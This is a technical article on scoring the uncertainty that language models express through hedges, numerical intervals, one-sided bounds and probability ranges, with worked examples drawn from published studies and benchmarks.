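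Sadi and colleagues measure how well hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less confident wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A model that always worded its wrong answers less confidently than its right ones would score 1, and a model whose wording was unrelated to accuracy would score 0.5. The five models together scored 0.56. The score is low mainly because of ties. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so in about 70% of such pairs both answers were hedged or neither was.

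The published figures also show how much the choice of conversion affects the score. The models attempted about 1,169 answers and got 56% of them right, so an evaluator who gave every answer a 56% chance of being correct would have a Brier score of 0.247. Using the fitted values of 36% for hedged answers and 60% for unhedged ones would lower the score to 0.239, the best that any conversion based on this two-way split could do. That removes about 3% of the uncertainty, while the Canadian analysts' forecasts removed 76%, though on a very different task. If the evaluator treated unhedged answers as certain and hedged ones as 50%, the score would be 0.376. That is a harsh reading of "likely" but a fair one of the plain statements, which sound certain to most readers.

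The questions with a missing detail test whether a model signals that it is guessing. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to the full ones, a difference that chance could explain. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and the study included no closed models, so the best current systems may do better.

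Hedges can be more informative when a model is instructed to use them. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a list of phrases, with worked examples, and used the human table to convert the phrases in the models' answers to numbers. AUROC was clearly above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and test. On science questions, GPT-4o's phrases separated right answers from wrong ones better than two standard measures that rely on token probabilities or repeated sampling, by about 5 percentage points of AUROC. On school mathematics problems, its phrases did worse than chance, so GPT-4o tended to sound surer when it was wrong. Fitted values could correct that score only by changing the ordinary order of the phrases, giving "very likely" a lower number than "possible", which would hide the fault from anyone who looked only at the score.

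## Numerical intervals from language models

When a user asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, it gave about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and, unprompted, added a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses this example to argue that intervals are a natural way for models to express uncertainty about a number. An evaluator can score such an interval without interpreting a phrase, because the true population will fall either inside or outside it. A range of probabilities for one event, such as "50% to 70%", can't be scored this way because no outcome can fall inside it. But the evaluator also has to know how often the interval is supposed to contain the true value, and GPT-5.1 didn't specify a rate.

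### The Winkler interval score

The standard score for an interval, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, adds a penalty for missing to the interval's width. If the interval is supposed to miss with probability a, the score is

width + (2/a) × the distance by which the truth falls outside,

and lower is better. A 90% interval should miss 10% of the time, so a is 0.1 and every unit of distance costs 20. The table scores four possible answers as 90% intervals, with all figures in millions of people.

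| Answer | Width | Score if the truth is 4.70 | Score if the truth is 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.76 exactly | 0 | 20 × 0.06 = 1.20 | 20 × 0.24 = 4.80 |
| 4.52 to 4.96 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 + 20 × 0.04 = 1.24 |
| 4.30 to 5.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A forecaster judged only on coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth, would give very wide intervals, such as "0 to 100 million". Requiring coverage of exactly 90% would not help much, because the forecaster could give very wide intervals for nine questions in ten and one that misses the truth for the tenth. Judging only on width would lead the forecaster to give a single number, since that is an interval of zero width.

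The Winkler score rewards honesty. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster considers raising the upper limit by 1,000 people. The extra width adds 1,000 to the score whatever happens. If the truth lies above the limit, the miss is 1,000 smaller, which lowers the score by 20,000. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score if the forecaster thinks there is more than a 1 in 20 chance that the truth is above the limit. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best answer leaves a 5% chance on each side. The two limits are quantiles, and the Winkler score is 20 times the sum of their quantile penalties.

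### Small models on estimation questions

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used this score on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Its benchmark, FermiEval, has 1,000 questions from the Science Olympiad, half for fitting corrections and half for testing. Both the answers and the limits the models had to give are whole powers of ten. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which were chosen for their low cost and are now old.

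On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Coverage also hardly changed with the confidence level requested. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% when the prompt asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

Rounding to whole powers of ten does not explain the shortfall. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) point out in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that a perfect forecaster restricted to whole numbers may have to cover more than the stated level. In their example, a forecaster assigns probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% to the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. As 80% intervals, "1 to 2" and "0 to 3" have the same expected score of 3, but the first contains the truth 80% of the time and the second always does.

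Epstein and colleagues then widened the intervals using conformal prediction. For each of the 500 fitting questions, they measured how far the truth lay outside the model's interval, using a negative number if it lay inside. For 99% intervals, they took the 496th smallest distance, which at most four questions could exceed, and extended both ends of every test interval by that amount. A distance of three powers of ten, for example, would widen an interval from 10⁵ to 10⁷ into one from 10² to 10¹⁰. The method guarantees coverage of at least 99% on average, provided the new questions are of the same kind as the fitting questions.

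| Level | Average score of the three models | After widening | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

For GPT-4o-mini alone, the score at the 99% level fell by 54%. The improvement shows how much overclaiming had worsened the models' scores, but the widened intervals are weak evidence of how well a model judges its own uncertainty. Like fitted values for hedges, they have the right coverage by construction. The widening also adds the same amount to every interval, whether the question is easy or hard.

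A few very large misses probably dominate the scores at the 99% level, where each power of ten by which an interval misses the answer adds 200 to the score. Missing one answer by 60 powers of ten would add 24 to the average over 500 questions. The researchers kept only questions with answers between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, though the models were not given this limit. Giving that whole range every time would have scored 200, better than any of the three models before their intervals were widened. At the 90% level, the same useless answer would also score 200, while the models averaged 29.3.

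Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own range of beliefs, without the extremes. This would explain why coverage stops rising as the requested level goes up, though other explanations might fit equally well. In another test, they built intervals from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to different whole numbers as the first token of its answer. Coverage at the 90% level rose from 63% to 85%, which looks like a clear improvement on its own, but the score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. At the 95% and 99% levels, both coverage and score improved.

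### Larger models on questions from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 larger and more recent models on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, about quantities such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% interval.

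None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Three models also gave 80% and 95% intervals, and their coverage fell short at those levels too. They widened their intervals at higher levels, but by too little, and the shortfall was largest at 95%.

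More reasoning usually improved coverage. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, though GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Newer models generally had better coverage than earlier ones from the same company, but this may not hold for every kind of forecast. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models did worse on fast-growing series that might suddenly change course.

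All the models tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were further off, which suggests that they widened their intervals somewhat for harder questions. This evidence is weakened because Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value. An unexpectedly small true value makes both figures large, which would produce some of this pattern even if the models did not adjust their intervals for difficulty.

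They applied the Winkler score to the logarithms of the limits and of the true value, so that questions about percentages could be compared with questions about populations. On this scale, an interval from 1 million to 2 million has the same width as one from 1 to 2. Taking logarithms does not change which answer is best, since the logarithm of a 5% quantile is the 5% quantile of the logarithm. But Greenberg notes that the log version cannot handle quantities that might be zero or negative. For example, a forecaster who thinks an accident may have killed nobody cannot include zero in the interval.

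The log scores also seem to depend heavily on very large misses. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32. If the logarithms are natural, an interval that contained the truth and had an upper limit about 1,500 times its lower limit would get the same score. A model that answered in millions when the question asked for single units could miss by a factor of a million, which would add about 276 to its score on that question and 0.28 to its average over 1,000 questions. GPT-5.1 had a clearly better log score than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage, possibly because it made fewer misses this large.

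Intervals were also too narrow in *CausalDS* (2026), which had 12 models analyse data and give 95% intervals for the size of causal effects. The intervals contained the true effect 79% of the time with clean data and 29% of the time under the worst measurement conditions. About 72% of the intervals that missed were centred close to the true effect but were too narrow, so widening alone could fix most of the misses. Most of the others were centred in the wrong place.

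None of this suggests that the models were exploiting the score. In FermiEval and QuantSightBench, they were prompted for an interval without being told how it would be scored, and wider intervals would have improved their Winkler scores.

### Intervals with no stated level

Most people who ask a model for a number do not specify a confidence level. Qin and Andriushchenko tested how models respond to prompts without one.

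| Model | Level in the prompt | Coverage | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.33% | 7.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 68.24% | 11.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 73.60% | 7.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 66.99% | 10.71 |

They conclude that models produce narrower and less well-calibrated intervals when they aren't given a confidence level. But they scored every interval as a 90% interval, even when the model hadn't been told to aim for 90%. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which was almost exactly right if they were intended as roughly 70% intervals, but badly overconfident if they were intended as 90% intervals. The Canadian analysts' apparent underconfidence was ambiguous in the same way.

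The assumed level can change which of two answers scores better. Suppose Montreal's true population is 5.00 million. The table shows the scores at three levels for GPT-5.1's range and for a wider range that contains the true value.

| Assumed level | Cost per unit of distance | 4.52 to 4.96 million | 4.30 to 5.10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.44 + 0.16 = **0.60** | 0.80 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.44 + 0.40 = 0.84 | **0.80** |
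| 90% | 20 | 0.44 + 0.80 = 1.24 | **0.80** |

GPT-5.1's range gets twice as bad a score at 90% as at 50%, and it beats the wider range only at 50%.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can score much worse if the evaluator assumes the wrong confidence level for its interval. Suppose the forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve. If it gives an honest 50% interval and the evaluator scores it as a 90% interval, its expected score is 77% worse than if it had given an honest 90% interval. With an honest 80% interval, its expected score is 8% worse. Leaving the confidence level out of the prompt worsened GPT-5.4's log score by 56% and Opus 4.6's by 53%, and some of that may be because the models gave intervals for a lower level.

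Poor calibration must also contribute, because both models fell well short even when the prompt asked for 90% intervals. To try to separate the two causes, an evaluator could ask the same model for 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% intervals on the same questions and check which are as wide as its unlabelled ranges. If the 70% intervals matched, the evaluator would compare the coverage of the unlabelled ranges with 70%. This only works for models that widen their intervals when asked for a higher level, and GPT-4o-mini may hardly have done so.

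Choosing the level from the results is riskier. Any model would look calibrated if the level were picked to match the observed coverage, and picking the level with the best score would always favour the lowest one, where the penalty for a miss is smallest.

Letting the model choose its own level creates another incentive problem. Greenberg's version of the interval score is Winkler's multiplied by a/2. This factor doesn't change which interval is best at a fixed level, but when the model can choose the level, the two versions favour opposite choices. The table gives the expected penalty, in standard deviations, for an honest forecaster whose beliefs follow a bell curve.

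| Level | Winkler's form | Greenberg's form |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.54 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 3.51 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 4.13 | 0.21 |

If a model could choose its own confidence level, it would name a level near zero and shrink its interval to a single number under Winkler's form, or name a level near 100% and give a very wide interval under Greenberg's. The evaluator should therefore set the level in the prompt, or ask for intervals at several fixed levels and average the scores.

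Another option is to ask for a whole probability distribution, from which the evaluator can read off an interval at any level. *OpenEstimate* (2025) did this with six leading models and real-world quantities. It found that the models' distributions were about as informative as five samples from the underlying data, which makes them useful mainly when data are scarce.

### Which intervals can be scored honestly

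Even a request for "a 90% interval" is ambiguous, because many different intervals have a 90% chance of containing the truth. One might run from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, and another from the 2% quantile to the 92% quantile. Brehmer and Gneiting, and Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020) in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, worked out which kinds of interval can be scored so that the honest answer is the best one.

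| What the forecaster must report | Can a score make honesty best? |
|---|---|
| The range between two fixed quantiles, such as 5% and 95% | Yes |
| The range of a fixed width most likely to contain the truth | Yes |
| Any one interval with a 90% chance of containing the truth | No |
| The shortest such interval | Not in general |
| The median or mean, "give or take" enough to reach 90% | Not with a smooth score |

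The results apply to broad classes of beliefs, with some technical conditions. For a range of fixed width, such as the most likely range spanning 200,000 people, the evaluator can count how often the range contains the true value. A smooth score, in the last row, is one whose expected value changes smoothly as the reported numbers change. Fissler and colleagues suspect that scores that are not smooth would not work either. These results matter for language models because "4.7 million, give or take 200,000" is a natural way to answer.

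No score can clearly favour the shortest interval in every case, even though that interval seems the most useful to ask for because it is the most precise answer at a given level. The argument builds on an example by Frongillo and Kash. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a bill will pass within the next month, with every moment equally likely, and a 10% chance that it will take three to six months. The shortest 90% interval is the first month. If the forecaster moves a tiny part of the 90% from the first month to the second, again spread evenly, the first month alone no longer reaches 90%, and the shortest interval becomes the first two months. The forecaster's beliefs have barely changed, so the expected scores of the two answers have barely changed either. A score that clearly favoured "one month" before must therefore still favour it, although the correct answer is now "two months".

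If beliefs follow a symmetric curve with a single peak, the shortest interval also leaves equal chances on each side. When beliefs are lopsided, the shortest interval and the equal-chance interval differ. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen at any moment, and the average wait is 10 days. The shortest 90% interval for the wait runs from 0 to 23 days, while the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles runs from about half a day to 30 days. The expected Winkler score, where lower is better, is 43.0 for the shortest interval and 39.7 for the quantile interval. A model that honestly gives its shortest interval will therefore have a worse expected score than an equally well-informed model that gives the quantiles.

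The prompts for FermiEval and QuantSightBench did not specify which kind of interval to give, so some of the models' losses could come from giving the wrong kind, though that can't explain such low coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their log score as a reward in training, which would favor quantile intervals. For an evaluation without training, it is simpler to ask directly for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

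Many scoring formulas reward honest quantiles, but Brehmer and Gneiting show that only Winkler's, apart from trivial changes, penalizes misses above and below equally and is unaffected by adding the same amount to the limits and the true value. The log version lacks the second property because it measures errors relative to the size of the quantity being estimated.

### Greenberg's practical objections

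Greenberg was designing an app to teach people calibration and found several faults in both the ordinary and the log versions of the interval score. The penalty has no limit, so one terrible answer can ruin an otherwise good record. Someone who admits to knowing nothing by giving an extremely wide interval also receives a huge penalty. An interval scores the same whether the true value is at its edge or in its middle. Users were also confused when they lost points for an interval that contained the true value.

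The last complaint matters less for a language model, because its score does not need to be encouraging. The evaluator can easily add credit for a well-centred answer by also asking for a median and scoring it by its distance from the truth. The penalty for admitting ignorance is a bigger problem, because a model allowed to skip questions would skip the ones it was least sure about. The penalty does not reward overclaiming, though, since a forecaster who knows nothing would expect an even worse score from a narrow interval.

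Greenberg's own rule, under which higher scores are better, gives an interval up to 10 points if the truth is at its centre and fewer towards the edges, and caps the loss at about 57 points. Greenberg acknowledges that the rule is not proper, and it encourages forecasters to give intervals that are too wide. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about the year of an event follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. When asked for a 90% interval under the app's settings, the forecaster would maximise their expected score by giving one about one and a half times as wide as the honest one, which they would expect to contain the truth almost 99% of the time.

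Brehmer and Gneiting's results offer a way to limit the penalty without this side effect. The evaluator can transform the limits and the truth with any function that always increases, and honest quantiles will still score best. For quantities that cannot be negative, one choice is x/(x + M), where M is a typical value fixed in advance. This turns zero into 0, M into 0.5 and infinitely large values into 1. No 90% interval can then score worse than 20, and the widest possible interval scores only 1, so even an interval with its upper end missing gets a finite score. However, large values become hard to tell apart. With M set at 5 million, 500 million becomes 0.990 and 5 billion becomes 0.999, so a tenfold error at that size would add almost nothing to the penalty.

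## One-sided bounds such as "more than 70%"

The Brier score needs a single probability, so it cannot score a forecast that the climate pattern La Niña has "more than a 70% chance" of forming. Taken literally, the forecast allows anything from just above 70% to 100%, but listeners take it less literally. *More than 50 percent or less than 70 percent chance* (Hohle and Teigen, 2017) reports three experiments with climate forecasts worded as "over" or "under" some percentage. In one, participants read about a glacier that might shrink to half its size and about rising seas. Some read that the chance was "over 30%" or "over 50%", and others that it was "under 50%" or "under 70%".

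The "under" forecasts had the higher numbers but made people think about why the event might not happen. Participants mostly gave reasons for melting when asked to explain an "over 30%" chance that the glacier would halve, and reasons why the melting might slow down when the forecast was "under 50%". They also thought "possible" suited the "over" forecasts and "uncertain" suited the "under" forecasts.

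When participants put a number on the forecasts, they chose one near the bound. *Investigating single bound probability estimates, motivated reasoning, and motivated memory regarding information* (Pearson, 2018), a master's thesis that followed up this work, reports averages of 52.4% for "over 50%", 48.1% for "under 50%" and 57% for "under 70%". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of this research, explains such readings with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs. Someone who expected 4 degrees of warming would not say "at least 1.5 degrees", so a listener who hears "at least 1.5" expects something like 1.7.

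Listeners use a bound to judge both how probable an event is and whether the speaker expects it. Participants thought that an expert who said "over 50%" expected the event and that one who said "under 70%" did not, even though they took "under 70%" to mean the higher probability. Converting each bound to a single number cannot reproduce both judgments.

Participants also took "over" as a sign that the chance was rising and "under" as a sign that it was falling. *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) describes a similar effect with revised forecasts, where people expect a forecast that has become more certain to become more certain still. A speaker may choose "over 60%" because last month's figure was 50%, so "over" can be a sound hint that the chance has risen. But it is not a sound hint about the speaker's next forecast, because a forecaster with consistent beliefs who was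 sure of saying 70% next month should already say 70% today. If the forecaster thinks next month's figure is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, today's should be 60%.

### How right a bound seems afterwards

Direction also affects how people judge a forecast once they know the outcome. In an award lecture, Teigen (2025, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*) recalled an early experiment with two forecasts about the oil price. One forecaster said it was "possible" that the price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A second group was told that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them thought the first forecaster was more right. When an event happens, the higher probability gets the better Brier score, so most of the second group chose the forecast that would have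 scored worse.

Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, suggest that some listeners might prefer "at least a 50% chance" to an exact "60%" if the event happens. They did not test that pair, and their experiments used forecasts of quantities, mostly with both a lower and an upper limit. In one experiment, two geologists predicted how far a flood would reach: 4 to 7 km with 50% probability, or 2 to 9 km with 90% probability. The water stopped at a distance that only the wider interval contained. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), participants rated the wider forecast 6.1 on average and the narrower one 3.2, although a 50% interval should miss half the time.

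Vaguer limits were rated even higher. When a lake rose by 70 cm, a forecast of "20–60 cm" was rated 4.2, while in a separate experiment a forecast that the lake "can" rise by 60 cm was rated 5.7. If people judge one-sided limits in the same way, a forecaster who wants to look right should choose limits so loose that they are never wrong. Training a language model on people's ratings of past forecasts would reward the same choice.

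### Bounds on quantities

A census can check "at least 4 million people live in the city", but an evaluator who marks bounds only as true or false will also reward "at least zero". To score the bound, the evaluator needs to know how sure the speaker meant to be. Statisticians define a one-sided limit by how often the truth may lie beyond it. In *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, a study of small samples, Owen (2025) builds a 95% interval from two such limits, each meant to be on the wrong side of the true average 2.5% of the time.

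With a stated level, the bound becomes a quantile. Statisticians call the first section's penalty for quantiles the quantile loss, or pinball loss. If the truth should fall below the bound with probability q, the loss is

q × (truth − bound) if the truth is above the bound, and

(1 − q) × (bound − truth) if it is below.

As with the limits of an interval, speakers minimize their expected loss by stating their honest bound, the value they think the truth will fall below with probability q.

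If a bound is given without a confidence level, the same honest bound can score well or badly depending on the level the evaluator assumes. Suppose a model's probability for the city's population is spread evenly between 3.9 and 4.9 million. The model then assigns 99% probability to "at least 3.91 million", 90% to "at least 4 million" and 50% to "at least 4.4 million". The table gives the expected loss, in millions, at three levels the evaluator might assume.

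| Bound | Assumed 99% sure | Assumed 90% sure | Assumed 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3.91 million | **0.005** | 0.049 | 0.245 |
| At least 4 million | 0.009 | **0.045** | 0.205 |
| At least 4.4 million | 0.125 | 0.125 | **0.125** |

Each bound scores best only in its own column. Treating "at least" as a guarantee, with q equal to zero, would be worse than any of these, because a bound would be penalized only if the truth fell below it, and "at least zero" would always get a perfect score. As with intervals, the evaluator should state the level in the question, for instance by asking for a number that the population has a 90% chance of exceeding.

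People can read even a plain number as a bound. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, told participants that 1,000 civilians were in danger and that it was likely, or unlikely, that half of them would survive, or die. They then asked for the exact number. In the first experiment, with 902 people, the average estimate was 554 survivors when it was likely that half would survive and 424 when it was unlikely. This pattern makes sense if participants read "half" as "at least half". About 69% of the estimates in each of the first two experiments fitted this reading. However, someone who took "half" to mean "roughly half" might fit it by chance half the time, so the share of people who actually read it as a bound could be much lower.

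This reading does not seem careless. In both experiments, people whose estimates fitted it were no more likely than others to contradict themselves in a related task, and in the first experiment they were slightly better with numbers. Mandel and Kelly also describe an earlier experiment, with numerals instead of the word "half", in which most participants took a number to mean "at least" that many.

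Whether an evaluator treats a number as a median or a lower bound can change the loss a lot. If a model answers "4 million" and the truth is 4.6 million, the loss is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 when the number is a median and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 when it is a lower bound with 90% confidence. Saying that a number is certain can make people more likely to read it as a lower bound. Teigen pointed out in the lecture that someone who is "certain" that Jack has two cars leaves open the possibility that he has three. Teigen and Juanchich (2024) compared "certain" statements with plain ones in nine studies with 2,784 participants. By Teigen's account, people found the plain statements more exact and more trustworthy.

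### Four ways to score a bound on a probability

A single outcome cannot show whether "at least 70% likely" was true, so a quantile loss does not help with bounds on probabilities. The threshold penalties from the first section can be used instead, and they are enough to derive, without an experiment, which answers each conversion rewards. Suppose the forecaster has an exact belief p and answers "at least b". This answer is consistent with the belief for any b up to p, and the most informative such answer is "at least p".

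The answer "at least b" puts the probability above every threshold below b but leaves the higher thresholds open. An evaluator might therefore penalize only mistakes at thresholds below b. If the event doesn't happen, there is a false alarm at each of them, and adding up the penalties and doubling the total, as for the Brier score, gives b². If the event happens, there are no mistakes at these thresholds, so the penalty is zero. The expected penalty is (1 − p)b², which is lowest when b is zero. This rule follows the literal meaning of the bound but rewards complete evasion, because "at least 0%" is never penalized and no other answer can score better.

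A second evaluator might take the midpoint between b and 100%, which turns "at least 70%" into 85%. The expected Brier score is then

((1 + b)/2 − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when the midpoint equals p, so the best bound is b = 2p − 1. A forecaster who believes 90% should say "at least 80%", and one who believes 72% should say "at least 44%". Each forecaster gains by understating the bound. An evaluator who knows the rule can still recover the belief exactly if it is above 50%, but an ordinary reader will take "at least 44%" to mean something not far above 44%.

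The third option is to score the bound as if it were the forecast, so that "at least 70%" counts as 70%. If the bound is b and the forecaster's probability is p, the expected score is (b − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at b = p. This rewards the tightest bound that the forecaster believes, but it also gives credit for information that the forecaster never supplied. Suppose 5% of events of some kind happen, and the forecaster knows that a particular one has only a 1% chance. "At least 1%" gives almost no information, since it is also true of an event with a 99% chance. Yet this rule gives it the same expected score as a forecast of exactly 1%, 0.0099, which is better than the 0.0115 for stating the base rate. A model could appear to know a lot about a set of rare events by answering "at least 1%" every time.

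The fourth conversion uses the base rate, g, to settle the thresholds that the bound leaves open. The converted forecast is above any threshold that is below b or below g, so "at least b" counts as the larger of b and g. In the rare-event example, "at least 1%" now counts as 5% and scores exactly the same as the base rate. Likewise, "at most c" counts as the smaller of c and g, so a forecaster must say "at most 1%" to get credit for knowing that the event is unusually unlikely.

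The table compares the four rules for a forecaster who believes the probability is 90% when the base rate is 40%. In the last answer, the forecaster claims more than they believe.

| Answer | Settled thresholds only | Midpoint | Bound as forecast | Base rate filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0% | **0** | 0.2500 | 0.9000 | 0.3400 |
| At least 40% | 0.0160 | 0.1300 | 0.3400 | 0.3400 |
| At least 70% | 0.0490 | 0.0925 | 0.1300 | 0.1300 |
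| At least 80% | 0.0640 | **0.0900** | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| At least 90% | 0.0810 | 0.0925 | **0.0900** | **0.0900** |
| At least 95% | 0.0903 | 0.0956 | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |

The first column leaves out some thresholds, so its figures are comparable only with one another. In the other three, the best possible score is 0.09, the same as for a plain "90%". Under these rules a bound can score as well as a number but never better, so a forecaster has no reason to prefer a bound. Under the first rule, a forecaster can avoid the whole penalty for uncertainty by replacing "90%" with "at least 0%".

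The last two columns differ only for bounds below the base rate. For these, filling in the base rate gives an empty answer such as "at least 0%" the same score as no answer. But if the forecaster believes 30% and the base rate is 40%, every bound from "at least 0%" to "at least 40%" counts as 40% and has an expected score of 0.22, while "at most 30%" would score 0.21. A forecaster who believes p and can give only lower bounds does not need to know the base rate, since "at least p" is never worse than any other lower bound. A forecaster who can choose between "at least" and "at most" does need to know it, or can avoid the problem by giving a number.

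The evaluator must fix the base rate in advance. If 40% of all bills pass but 80% of those that reach a final vote do, "at least 70%" is scored as 70% under the first base rate and 80% under the second. An evaluator who chose between them after the vote could raise or lower the score. If no base rate is defensible, using 50% keeps the same incentives, but an answer that says nothing about a rare event is then scored as a poor forecast.

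### The literal bound or the listener's inference

Hohle and Teigen's averages show how people understand these bounds, so we can check the conversions against them. The last column again uses a base rate of 40%.

| Statement | Listeners' average | Bound as forecast | Midpoint | Base rate filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 52.4% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Under 50% | 48.1% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
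| Under 70% | 57% | 70% | 35% | 40% |

The midpoint is more than 20 points away from listeners' estimates in every row. Using the bound itself as the forecast comes closest, or ties for closest, in all three. Filling in the base rate matches listeners' estimates well for "over 50%" but is 17 points too low for "under 70%", because listeners assume the speaker had a reason to mention 70% and the base rate doesn't reflect that.

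People may also forget the bound. In two studies, with 101 and 92 participants, Pearson showed people forecasts such as a climate scientist's view that a prediction about polar bears was "more than 60%" or "less than 60%" likely to come true. After filling in questionnaires about their beliefs, participants rated the "more than" forecasts as more credible. Very few remembered that the number had come with a bound, although Pearson had expected them to remember the direction longer than the number. The studies were small and conducted online, but they suggest that some readers of "more than 60%" and "less than 60%" will remember the same figure.

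There is a good case for holding a model to what readers infer from its answer. If it believes 90% and says "at least 20%", the statement is true, but a reader who settles on 22% has an expected Brier score 0.46 worse than that of a reader who knows the model's belief. A user who relied on the answer could fairly complain, even though it was literally correct.

However, the inference depends on things the model may not control. Teigen notes that a bound can come from the conversation rather than the speaker. If a user asks whether the chance is above 50% and the model replies "yes, over 50%", the user chose the number, so a model that believes 90% has not been evasive. Speakers also prefer round numbers, and say "more than 60%" far more often than "more than 59%", so a speaker who believes 68% might naturally say "more than 60%". Holding the model to every inference would also make it responsible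 for a trend it never meant to suggest.

For answers to a fixed set of questions, an evaluator can largely avoid the choice by announcing that a bound will count as the larger of the bound and the base rate. A model that optimizes its expected score will then give the tightest lower bound it believes whenever its probability is above the base rate. Listeners assume that a helpful speaker does the same. Suppose readers add about 2 points to a lower bound, as they did for "over 50%". A model that believes 90% would answer "at least 90%", and readers would end up near 92%, which adds 0.0004 to their expected score. Under the midpoint rule, the same model would answer "at least 80%" and readers would end up near 82%, which adds 0.0064.

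That doesn't help with ordinary conversations, where the model wasn't told of any rule beforehand. For these, the evaluator can check the literal claim over many answers, as the first section described, and separately ask readers what probability they inferred from the text. If events called "at least 20%" happen 90% of the time while readers infer 22%, the bound is accurate but leaves readers badly informed. Combining the two results into one score would hide this difference.

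All four derivations assume that the forecaster has an exact probability in mind and chooses how much of it to reveal. But sometimes the evidence supports only "at least 70%", and that is the forecaster's whole belief. Counting it as 70% uses the most cautious probability the forecaster allows, while counting it as 85% uses one the forecaster never settled on. Such a belief is harder to score honestly because it is a set of probabilities rather than a single one.

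## Ranges of probability such as "50% to 70%"

*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) introduces a dispute about belief with two coins. A forecaster knows that the first is fair, but knows only that the second has a chance of landing heads between 5% and 95%. Everyone agrees that the forecaster should give heads a 50% probability on the first coin. Some would also say 50% for the second, since nothing favours heads over tails. The philosopher Jim Joyce objects that a firm 50% treats the evidence as if it ruled out the other chances, and thinks the right belief is the whole range from 5% to 95%.

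Philosophers and statisticians call such a belief an imprecise probability. It is a set of probabilities, usually all the values between a lower and an upper limit, though the set can have gaps. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe a coin found near a factory that makes only two kinds, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three-quarters. A belief about whether that coin will land heads might contain only 25% and 75%.

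Thin evidence is one reason to hold a range. If a forecaster saw three red balls go into an urn but didn't see the other seven, the chance of drawing red could be anything from 30% to 100%. Another reason is disagreement between sources. A language model that finds one good forecast of 50% and another of 70% could reasonably answer "50% to 70%". Elga (2010) disagrees, arguing in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that rational beliefs are always exact.

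### Three conversions and a penalty for width

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 50% and 70%. To apply the Brier score, an evaluator has to pick one value from the range, such as the midpoint or whichever value turns out best or worst for the forecaster. Each cell below gives the score if it rains, followed by the score if it stays dry.

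| Value used | "50% to 70%" | "0% to 100%" | "60%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 0.09, 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.16, 0.36 |
| Least favourable | 0.25, 0.49 | 1, 1 | 0.16, 0.36 |
| Midpoint | 0.16, 0.36 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.16, 0.36 |

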